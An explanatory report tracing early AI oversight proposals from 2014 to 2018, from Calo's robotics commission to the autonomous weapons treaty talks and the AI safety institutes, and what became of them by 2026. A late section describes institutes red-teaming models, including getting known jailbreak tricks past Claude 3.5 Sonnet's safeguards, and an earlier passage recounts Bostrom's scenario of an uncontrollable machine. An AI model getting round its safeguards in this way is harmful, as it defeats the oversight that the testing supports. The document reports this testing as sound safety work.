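# Early proposals for AI oversight (2014–2018) and what became of them by 2026

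## What was proposed between 2014 and 2018, and how its fate can be judged

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checks by governments, courts, professions and companies on how people build and use AI systems. Between 2014 and 2018, lawyers, researchers, companies and parliaments, mostly in the United States and Europe, proposed some of the first detailed schemes for it. These included a new government agency, a treaty, a set of shared principles, and a promise to stop work under certain conditions.

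The early proposals had little existing law to build on. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, wrote that AI had so far risen in a "regulatory vacuum". A few American states had passed laws on driverless vehicles and drones, but legislatures had otherwise done very little specific to AI, and courts had barely begun to decide who is liable when an AI system causes harm.

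### Robots, algorithms and the AI of the time

The AI these writers knew did narrow jobs. Calo's *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014) discussed driverless cars, delivery drones, high-speed trading software, surgical robots and radios that choose their own frequency. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), written by a panel of seventeen experts, was the first report of AI100, a long-running Stanford University study. It stated that no "general purpose" AI existed, and that each application took years of focused research and had to be built in its own way.

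Excitement about AI at the time centred on machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from data. Tutt (2017), in *An FDA for Algorithms*, pointed to AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016, and to IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. His examples of failure included Watson answering "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, Google's image software labelling photographs of Black people as gorillas, and a death to which Tesla's driver-assistance system may have contributed when it did not brake for a lorry turning across the road. Tutt stressed that nobody knew precisely why these systems had failed. None of the systems he discussed could draft a contract or debug a program, and ChatGPT, the first widely used general-purpose chatbot, was still years away.

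Calo used "robots" to mean machines that sense the world, process what they sense and then act on it. The last step matters legally because American law generally stops users from suing a software company for the loss when a word processor freezes and destroys a document, but this protection does not extend to physical injury. The novelist Cory Doctorow objected that he could think of no legal principle that would suit a robot and not a computer. Tutt similarly argued that algorithms were the right thing to regulate, because their changing nature had created the problem.

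The two camps were closer than their words suggest. Both worried about software whose behaviour its makers could not foresee, in legal systems that assign blame largely according to what people intended or could have foreseen. But the choice of word still determined what a rule covered. Calo recounts that Nevada's 2011 driverless-car law defined an autonomous vehicle as one in which AI took over from a human operator in any way. This definition covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, so the state had to repeal the law and write a new one.

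In 2026 oversight has a different target, frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that roughly match or exceed the most advanced ones of their time. A company trains one such model, and its customers then put it to thousands of uses that nobody listed beforehand. An overseer who waits for a particular product, such as a car or a medical device, may therefore act too late or look in the wrong place. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024) observed that policymakers were increasingly looking to regulate AI as a technology and not only in its applications. The instruments changed much less than the target did. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, lists licensing regimes, pauses and new national and international institutions among the proposals for advanced systems, and all of these had been suggested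 by 2018.

Scherer came closest to anticipating the new object of oversight. He noted that one person with a personal computer could do AI development, which would make it hard to police. But he also thought that computing power might turn out to be crucial to more sophisticated systems. In that case, he reasoned, only governments and large corporations might be able to build them for many years, and regulators can easily find large corporations.

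### The alarm and the reply

The proposals gained attention partly because well-known people were afraid of AI. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine far more intelligent than people might pursue its goal in ways its makers never intended, and that they might be unable to stop it. That August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended the book and tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October, CBS News reported, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that he was "increasingly inclined to think there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps at both the national and international levels. Early in 2015, Bill Gates and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak voiced similar fears about the long-term risks. Scherer found this striking because technology executives do not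 usually invite regulation.

Musk made his fullest case in July 2017, to a meeting of US state governors. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he said that governments usually set up a regulatory agency only after bad things happen, the public protests and many years pass. He said society can live with that delay for car accidents or faulty drugs, because they harm some people and not civilisation as a whole, but with AI it would be too late by the time governments reacted. He also argued that a company that slows down on its own will lose to its rivals, and its shareholders will ask why it is not moving faster, so only a regulator can make every team pause.

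These arguments can be judged separately because they assume different degrees of danger. The one about competition assumes only a serious danger that companies would do too little to prevent, and it would apply to many industries. The claim that waiting is fatal assumes a danger to civilisation itself, and Musk offered the governors little support for that beyond his own exposure to "the most cutting edge AI".

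Many researchers thought Musk's call premature or badly aimed. Two days later, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested a more modest starting point: "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." Etzioni (2017), in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, accused Musk of confusing science with science fiction, but acknowledged valid concerns about weapons, jobs and privacy. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was also critical. Within weeks, Fortune (2017) reported, Musk had added "a dose of pragmatism" to his warnings.

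The AI100 panel had given a more considered version of this reply a year earlier. It held that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, because the term has no clear definition and the risks differ greatly from one field to another. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quoted that judgement with approval. At least sixteen US agencies already governed parts of the economy that AI affected. When the White House asked for comments in 2016, most respondents thought existing regulatory structures would be enough, with adaptations where necessary, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016).

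This reply had fewer independent sources than it might appear, since Brooks and Etzioni both sat on the AI100 panel. Calo, who also sat on it, wanted a new federal body but thought it "deeply inadvisable" to create a full enforcement agency at that stage. The panel's evidence was also more about how to regulate than when. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* relied on a study of privacy law in which strict, detailed rules in Spain and France led companies to do the minimum, while broader goals in the United States and Germany, backed by tough transparency requirements and real enforcement, worked better. That supports writing broad rules and enforcing them, but doesn't show that governments should wait. The argument about different fields was better, but it depended on AI systems being specialised, and general-purpose models have made it much weaker.

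Official opinion still leaned toward the panel's view. *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, a study of 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018, describes enthusiasm for ethics codes and caution about regulation. Governments and other bodies warned that rules might stifle innovation or that the technology was too uncertain to regulate. They hardly ever raised such doubts about ethics codes, though the same uncertainty might apply there too.

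### The instruments on offer

Anyone who wanted oversight could borrow methods from older industries. The mildest is an advisory body, a group of experts who answer questions from agencies, lawmakers and courts but cannot give orders. Licensing, or pre-market approval, is much stronger because a company may not release a product until a public authority has approved it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medicines, and Tutt wanted something similar for certain algorithms.

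Certification is an official or independent finding that a system meets a standard. When it is optional, companies need a reason to seek it. Scherer proposed using liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, as that reason. People harmed by a certified system would have to prove that someone was careless (negligence), while the company behind an uncertified system would pay even if it had taken care (strict liability).

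Soft law consists of principles, standards and pledges that guide conduct but that no court enforces. The best-known early example is the Asilomar Principles, which came out of a January 2017 conference in California held by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. A moratorium is a temporary halt to some kind of research, development or use, either agreed by the parties or imposed by a government. Companies can also promise to stop only under certain conditions, as the AI developer OpenAI did in its 2018 charter.

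Some proposals would have created a duty to disclose. The computer scientist Toby Walsh wanted machines to identify themselves as machines, and the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, wanted public agencies to publish assessments of the systems they use. Other proposals relied on treaties, which bind the states that join them. Thousands of researchers signed an open letter in 2015 supporting an international ban on some autonomous weapons, and the scholars Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith wanted governments to found an international AI organisation. The European Parliament combined different instruments in a 2017 resolution on robotics.

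Scherer also listed some odder possibilities. Governments might require AI companies to buy insurance, or let AI systems own property and be sued in their own right. They might also set a "minimum wage" for AI systems, high enough to cover the harm those systems could be expected to cause.

He also explained why the choice was hard. Approval before release works badly if developers need little visible equipment, live in different countries, assemble parts that strangers wrote for other purposes, and produce something outsiders cannot inspect. Acting only after harm occurs also has problems, because courts may not find anyone who could have foreseen the harm, and compensation is of little use after a catastrophe.

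The table gives the main proposals in order of year.

| Who proposed it | Year | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Calo | 2014 | A federal commission to advise the rest of government on robotics and AI |
| Signatories of the autonomous weapons letter | 2015 | A ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control |
| Scherer | 2016 | An agency to certify AI systems as safe, with lighter liability for those it certifies |
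| Walsh | 2016 | A law requiring autonomous systems to identify themselves as such |
| Asilomar Principles | 2017 | Shared principles for AI research, ethics and long-term risks |
| European Parliament | 2017 | EU liability rules for robots, a register of advanced robots and a European agency |
| Tutt | 2017 | A federal agency to approve certain algorithms before anyone sells them |
| Musk | 2017 | A regulator able to hold developers back until it is satisfied that going on is safe |
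| AI Now Institute | 2018 | Published impact assessments for automated decision systems in public agencies |
| OpenAI | 2018 | A pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to building human-level AI, and to help it instead |
| Erdélyi and Goldsmith | 2018 | An intergovernmental organisation for AI policy |

### How to judge what became of a proposal

These proposals differ so much that comparing them with the law and institutions of December 2026 requires a common description. We can describe each one by answering four questions: who does the overseeing, which systems or activities the scheme covers, what triggers action (such as an accident or a plan to sell a product), and what force the result has, from advice that anyone may ignore to an order backed by penalties.

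In 2017, for example, Musk called for a government regulator to oversee every team building AI, and he mentioned the Federal Aviation Administration as the kind of body he had in mind. Its oversight would be binding, and any team that wanted to proceed would first have to convince the regulators. But Musk did not say what counted as AI or what evidence should convince a regulator, so his idea can only be compared loosely with an actual law. Scherer and Tutt made much more detailed proposals, which can be compared more closely.

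A proposal can be classed as adopted, transformed, stalled or abandoned. It is adopted if it is in force or operating today with much the same task, target and legal force. It is transformed if the core task survives but the body that does it, the systems it covers or its legal force has changed. It is stalled if governments or companies still formally pursue it but haven't achieved the result it asked for. It is abandoned if no institution does the task and no official process to achieve it is under way. A package such as the European Parliament's resolution may need a separate verdict for each part. "Transformed" is a broad category, because the systems under oversight changed almost everywhere with the move from robots and algorithms to frontier models, so it helps to specify what changed and by how much.

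Whether an early proposal caused a later rule is a separate question. Here, "descent" means that documents show the rule drew on the proposal, and "resemblance" means only that the two look alike. Tutt's article has the kind of evidence needed to show descent, although it links two proposals rather than a proposal and a law. In a footnote, he calls Calo's paper one "to which this Article is indebted".

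Resemblance between an early proposal and a later law is much easier to find than evidence of influence. Scherer suggested in 2016 that an agency might forbid developers to test uncertified AI on machines above a certain level of computing power. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation, also uses a computing threshold, but to identify general-purpose models that carry extra duties. Without a document connecting the proposal to the Act, the similarity is little proof of influence. Legislators can arrive at the same idea independently, particularly when they and the early proposers all borrow from the regulation of medicines and aircraft.

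## The campaign to ban autonomous weapons by treaty

The proposal to restrict autonomous weapons is the oldest of these. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, unlike a remotely piloted drone, for which a person chooses each target. Campaigners were asking governments for restrictions before 2014, and diplomats were still discussing the request in Geneva in November 2026.

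### What the first campaigners asked for

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, published a report on "lethal autonomous robotics". He called on every state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until states had agreed on an international framework. His list did not include research. Each government could have declared a moratorium without waiting for a treaty. The same month, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which went further and called for a permanent ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons.

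The first intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons took place in May 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties asked only for an informal meeting of experts to "discuss the questions" that the new technology raised. They held two more such meetings, in 2015 and 2016.

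The AI researchers who signed the open letter of July 2015 wanted a narrower ban than the campaign did, covering only "offensive" weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" left room for defensive systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and the signatories excluded cruise missiles and drones for which people make all the targeting decisions. They thought autonomous weapons would be feasible within years, not decades. They warned that because the weapons would need no rare materials, an arms race between major powers would eventually let terrorists and dictators acquire them.

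The forecast about timing was roughly right. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons had reached the battlefield in Ukraine by August 2026. But the signatories did not define "meaningful human control", and governments still disagree about how much control a person must have.

### Why one objector can stop a treaty

The CCW had 128 parties in November 2026, and they decide by consensus, without a vote. The chair asks whether the meeting accepts a proposal. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to a UN transcript, the chair asked, "May I take it that the Preparatory Committee wishes to proceed accordingly?" If nobody objects, the chair declares the matter decided. A single delegation's objection blocks the proposal, and its supporters must then drop it or rewrite it until the objector stays silent.

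The parties need consensus to adopt an agenda, give an expert group its mandate, accept the group's report, open negotiations and adopt the finished protocol. An opponent can therefore hold up the process without arguing about weapons. Stop Killer Robots reported that in March 2022 Russia blocked basic procedural decisions for two days, until the Brazilian chair made the meeting informal, which ended the recording and live streaming. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes a similar episode in November 2024, when Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the role of observers.

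The UN General Assembly decides by vote, with one vote for each member state and no vetoes. A resolution needs a majority of those voting, or two-thirds on important questions. Its resolutions on weapons do not bind states, but it can convene treaty negotiations or adopt a treaty text and open it for signature. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it the following week by 154 votes to 3.

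A treaty binds only the states that join it, and Russia, a major arms exporter, never joined the Arms Trade Treaty. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty can wait for the military powers to agree in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), or negotiate elsewhere and probably get a treaty that those powers don't join.

States might also be able to get around objectors by using the CCW's own rules. Stop Killer Robots explained in its August paper that under Article 8 of the convention, any state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agrees. The campaign counted 66 parties that had already said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text, which would be just enough if all of them also supported this procedure. But Article 8 also requires the conference to adopt any new protocol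 in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus. An objector might therefore still be able to block the result.

### From expert meetings to a draft text

At the end of 2016 the parties replaced the informal meetings with a standing Group of Governmental Experts, open to every party. In 2018 the United States, Russia and a few other countries stopped the group from moving toward formal treaty talks, according to POLITICO's *US, Russia block formal talks on whether to ban "killer robots"* (2018).

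In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm that international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, applies fully to autonomous weapons. They also affirm that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. The principles are not legally binding and do not prohibit any weapon.

The CCW's review conference, held every five years, can decide to start work on a new protocol. The sixth, in December 2021, ended without agreement to negotiate one. Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the major military powers for frustrating a majority of countries. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* listed Austria and New Zealand among the countries that wanted a total ban, and Russia and the United States among the opponents.

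Supporters then turned to the General Assembly, which adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4. That year the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. He wanted the treaty to prohibit weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate all other autonomous weapons. This approach gradually replaced the proposal for a total ban in diplomatic talks.

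In November 2023 the CCW parties asked the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). The group therefore had to draft the contents of an agreement without knowing whether it would be binding. Reaching Critical Will said in its *CCW Report* that the mandate was written to give "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". At consultations in New York, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said this was the group's first three-year mandate, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

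The group drafted a "rolling text". The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Agreement on any part of the text was provisional until the group agreed on all of it.

Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly during a week of talks in March 2026. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, counted just over 40 willing states at the start and more than 70 at the end, after a group of African states joined. The General Assembly had already called on the parties to complete the text "with a view to future negotiation", in a resolution that 156 states supported (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

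In den Bosch nevertheless told Reuters in March that states would realistically miss Guterres's 2026 deadline. He also warned, in Le Poidevin's report, that without agreement in Geneva some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty. In August Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated their joint appeal of 2023. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN (2026) transcript, and sent it to the Seventh Review Conference.

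### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Before the conference, 50 states led by Ireland proposed that experts negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year. This timetable comes from Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

Russia disrupted the first day, 16 November, by disputing observers' rights to take part, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The European Union was one of the observers whose right to speak was in question, according to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026).

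Most of the governments taking part wanted negotiations. JURIST, a legal news service, reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this majority. By the middle of the week, the campaign had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Its August figure of 130 was higher because it covered statements made over many years and included countries that were not parties to the CCW.

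The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already governed the technology. Supporters tried to win both over by weakening their proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the changes through the week.

| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
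| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as a possible substitute for "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

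Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold clearly favours a treaty, and he drew partly on what delegates told each other in the corridors of a closed meeting. He and JURIST both hold the United States responsible too, but the objections he describes from the last hours are Russian. Under the consensus rule, no other opponent needed to object once Russia had, so it is hard to know how far the United States would have gone alone.

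The final decision gives the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument. The group must then recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties are not required to adopt it by the end of 2028, and they would again need consensus to make it binding.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Negotiators quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) insisted that it was better than nothing. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2015 letter, called the result "an empty agreement".

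The mandates of 2023 and 2026 support a modest version of the Swiss view. The experts were first told to formulate elements of an instrument and are now to write the instrument itself. But the parties still haven't settled whether it should bind them, the question that divided them, and every opponent kept its veto. After twelve years of talks, it is hard to call this change significant.

### The case against a treaty

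The objectors mainly argue that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, to take precautions, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. These duties apply whatever weapon an army uses. The United States would largely leave it to each state to impose controls that fit this law, and Britain has made a similar argument.

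Supporters of a treaty reply that these rules depend on a person making the judgement and were not designed for automated targeting. A commander who releases a weapon to search a wide area for several hours may not know what it will hit, so it could be hard to prove that anyone intended an unlawful attack. Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons, as the objectors say, but it does not specify how large an area a weapon may search, or for how long, before a commander has lost control of it. A treaty could set limits on both.

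Definitions are another difficulty. In 2018 China said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but under its definition a weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it once it started and it could learn and expand its own abilities. Few armies would want such a weapon, so the ban might have changed little.

A broad definition of autonomous weapons might cover missile defences that navies have used for decades. Stop Killer Robots argues that states should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating. States settled the definition of a cluster munition this way, while negotiating the 2008 treaty that bans those weapons. Waiting for a perfect definition before negotiations start would give the objectors another veto.

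The objectors also argue that autonomous weapons may spare civilians. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that better sensors and more precise targeting could reduce accidental deaths. Even Heyns accepted in his 2013 report that robots would not kill out of anger, fear or revenge. The signatories of the 2015 letter acknowledged that machines could reduce casualties for the side that owned them, but feared this would make going to war easier.

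Armies rarely let outsiders see the evidence on whether autonomous weapons are in fact more precise. If they are, that is a reason to permit some of them under rules, as Guterres's design would. It is a more serious problem for the campaign's demand to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people. If a machine could recognise combatants more reliably than a frightened soldier, such a ban might lead to more civilian deaths. Campaigners would then have to argue on moral grounds that no machine should decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

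Much of the current alarm concerns technology other than autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots cited reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Iran and Gaza, but the systems in those reports mainly helped people choose targets. The ban proposed in the 2015 letter would not cover these systems if people really made the decisions, and it is unclear whether they do when an officer approves a machine's suggestions in a few seconds.

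### What governments agreed outside the CCW

Some governments have made written promises that fall short of a treaty. In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding political declaration on responsible military use of AI. Dozens of countries endorsed it, but China did not. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but their statement does not cover drones or other conventional weapons.

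Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026), China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but that is a general statement about AI, not a rule about weapons.

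Even if both governments kept to Bessent's version, it would require less than the campaigners ask for, because a person can be "involved" in a decision by approving a list of targets without checking it. The two countries also have no agreed way to verify what happens inside each other's command centres.

### Stalled or transformed

The treaty ban is stalled. Governments are still formally pursuing it, and the expert group has a mandate until the end of 2028, but no treaty specifically prohibits or restricts autonomous weapons. The national moratoria Heyns proposed look abandoned, since the Geneva mandate does not include them.

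The first campaigners wanted a complete prohibition, while most diplomats now discuss a mixture of bans and rules. The idea could be called transformed for that reason, but only the request has changed. In the 2019 principles and the political declaration, states agreed on general language about human responsibility, but neither document obliges an army to give up a weapon.

Supporters could still take the matter to the General Assembly or negotiate among themselves, as states did to ban landmines in 1997. Le Poidevin noted that several European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they felt threatened by Russia. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could begin without Russia's consent, but it could also lose members in a crisis.

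## A public body of technical experts, from the robotics commission to AI safety institutes

Unlike a treaty, a national body of technical experts does not need other states' consent. In September 2014 Calo, then an assistant professor of law at the University of Washington, suggested that the United States create one, a Federal Robotics Commission. Its staff would advise the officials, lawmakers and judges who had to make decisions about robots and AI but understood the technology less well.

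Nobody founded the commission, but nine years after Calo proposed it, Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute. These government bodies test advanced AI models and study their risks, usually without the power to block the models. They do some of what Calo wanted, and the American one is part of an agency he considered poorly suited to the job.

### Borrowing engineers from NASA

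Calo began with the case of Toyota drivers who had complained that their cars sped up unexpectedly, causing deaths and injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, found that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal, but some experts suspected the software. Congress told the Department of Transportation to look for an electronic cause. The regulator lacked the expertise to work out how the cars' software and hardware interacted, so it asked NASA for help, because NASA's engineers build complex, partly autonomous machines. In February 2011 the transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, announced the result: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas."

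Calo thought that relying on NASA's engineers had worked once but could not continue. They had their own work building spacecraft, and driverless cars would soon run on far more complicated software than cars did in 2010.

The evidence was less conclusive than LaHood's announcement implied. NASA's engineers had found no proof of an electronic fault, but they also reported that no reasonable amount of testing could rule one out. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota responsible for a fatal crash after a software expert testified about defects in the code that controlled the throttle. Experts clearly help a regulator, but they may still be unable to give it a definite answer.

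Calo found similar gaps in other agencies. When people worried that drones would spy on them, aviation officials at first replied that their expertise was in safety, not civil liberties. The communications regulator had spent ten years studying radios that choose their own frequency, and was still taking comments on how to allow them. The Food and Drug Administration had approved surgical robots by comparing them to ordinary keyhole surgery, which some critics thought too hasty. Calo complained that each agency learned slowly and on its own, and that what one learned rarely reached the others.

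### A small commission that would give advice

The commission would have started with a handful of engineers and computer scientists working alongside experts in law and policy. Calo hoped that a decent salary and the glamour of robotics would draw people away from companies and universities.

He gave it six tasks. It would direct federal money to basic research, draw skilled technologists into government, and advise lawmakers at the federal, state and local levels. It would also advise other federal agencies, for example the transport department on driverless cars and the financial regulator on high-speed trading. Finally, it would bring together companies, academics, officials and campaigners from the United States and abroad, and file briefs in court cases involving complicated software.

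Calo wanted the robotics commission to be "a repository of expertise", so that agencies which already had legal powers would make fewer avoidable mistakes. It would not make rules or punish anyone. He accepted that robots threatened privacy, jobs and physical safety, but he saw nothing yet that called for rules specific to robots.

Calo considered giving the work to one of three existing bodies instead: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards; the White House science office; or the research service that works for Congress. He conceded that any of them could store knowledge about complex software, and the White House office had already employed a leading roboticist. But he thought it would be awkward for an institution that advised on one matter, such as standards, or served one client, such as Congress, to start advising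 everyone. He also thought that scattering expertise over several agencies would make less sense as robots became more important, so he preferred "starting from scratch with a new mandate".

His other, more ambitious reason was that if robotics became as important as cars or broadcasting, the country would want to already have the "kernel" of an agency that could one day coordinate and regulate it "in earnest".

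### Would it have grown into a regulator?

That remark gave his critics some support. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* predicted that the commissioners would subvert Calo's good intentions by seeking bigger budgets and more power. The magazine, which generally favours small government, feared the commission would do to robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had done to nuclear power.

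The nuclear example is weak evidence that an advisory body will grow into a regulator, because Congress gave the nuclear commission the power to license reactors when creating it in the 1970s. But Calo's own examples are not reassuring either. The Federal Radio Commission of the 1920s, which he cited as proof that new technologies lead to new agencies, licensed radio stations from the start. He also ruled out regulation by his proposed commission only "in any initial incarnation". He and Reason therefore agreed that it might become a regulator, but disagreed about whether that would be bad.

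Frank Tobe, who published the industry newsletter The Robot Report, had a different objection. In Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014), he noted that Calo had left out existing coordination through a National Robotics Initiative, a national roadmap for robotics, two groups of interested members of Congress, and the White House science office. Tobe thought any attempt to "go it alone" would waste an opportunity.

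This criticism was fair for two of the six tasks, funding research and bringing people together, because others were already doing them. It applies less to the advisory tasks, since a car regulator could not use a robotics roadmap to determine whether a throttle was faulty.

### Two official answers in 2016

Two years later, in October 2016, Britain's House of Commons Science and Technology Committee proposed a similar body. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, called for a Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists would sit on it with computer scientists and engineers. They would study the social, ethical and legal effects of AI, develop principles for its use, and advise the government on any regulation needed. Like Calo's commission, it would have been permanent,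 mixed in its membership and purely advisory, but it would have worked more on ethics than on engineering.

Officials in the Obama White House came to a different conclusion the same month. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* recommended that agencies first check whether their existing rules covered a risk, and adapt those rules if they did not. Most respondents to the White House's consultation had said the same. The officials agreed with Calo about the shortage of knowledge, but did not think that fixing it required a new institution. They recommended that agencies consult senior technical experts and exchange more staff with the outside world.

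The British government never set up the MPs' commission. In November 2017 it instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to advise ministers on the use of data and AI. The centre published reviews on subjects including online targeting and bias in algorithms. The MPs may have influenced its creation, but in June 2017 the Royal Society and the British Academy had also recommended a new body to oversee the use of data.

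Ministers said they would eventually establish the centre in law, which would have made it harder to close, but they did not. Its advisory board ended in September 2023, and in February 2024 the government renamed what remained the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, a team inside the science department. The independent standing commission that the MPs wanted looks abandoned. By then, both governments were focusing on a narrower, more technical task.

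### Testing models before release

ChatGPT made general-purpose AI famous at the end of 2022. In 2023 Britain created a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced models, and in November, at a summit at Bletchley Park, it turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration announced an American institute the same week and put it inside NIST. Neither government waited for a new law, which is probably one reason they acted so quickly. An independent American commission of the kind Calo described would have needed an act of Congress.

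The new institutes' main task was testing companies' AI models before release, a task Calo had not listed. The developer usually starts by giving the testers access over the internet, while the model stays on the developer's computers. The testers may also ask for a version with some safeguards removed, because they learn little about a model's knowledge if it refuses every dangerous question.

They then test what the model can do. To measure its skill at hacking, they can place it in an isolated network and see whether it can break into a machine there. For biology, they might give the same laboratory problem to two groups of novices, one with the model and the other with only a search engine. The difference between the groups' results is called "uplift", the extra ability the model gives a person. They also test the safeguards by trying to trick the model into answering requests it should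 refuse.

The two institutes tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024. They examined its safeguards and its abilities in biology, hacking and software development. The American testers found that publicly known tricks got past the safeguards in most cases. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, now run their tests on Inspect, free software that the British institute wrote.

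After testing, the institute gives its findings to the developer, who decides what to fix and when to release the model. Testers can show that a model can do something dangerous by getting it to do it. If they fail, the model may be harmless, or they may not have found the right way to ask. A clean result is therefore limited evidence of safety. NASA could not prove Toyota's software faultless for the same reason.

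### Access that others can withdraw

The British institute can't compel companies to share their models unless Parliament passes a law giving it that power. The EU AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to demand information. The British institute has still achieved a good deal through cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, although that figure comes from the government's own annual accounts.

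In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test their models since 2024, and in May 2026 many other leading developers agreed to do the same, according to Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*. An executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 also legally required frontier developers to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump cancelled the order within hours of taking office in January 2025, but the voluntary testing continued.

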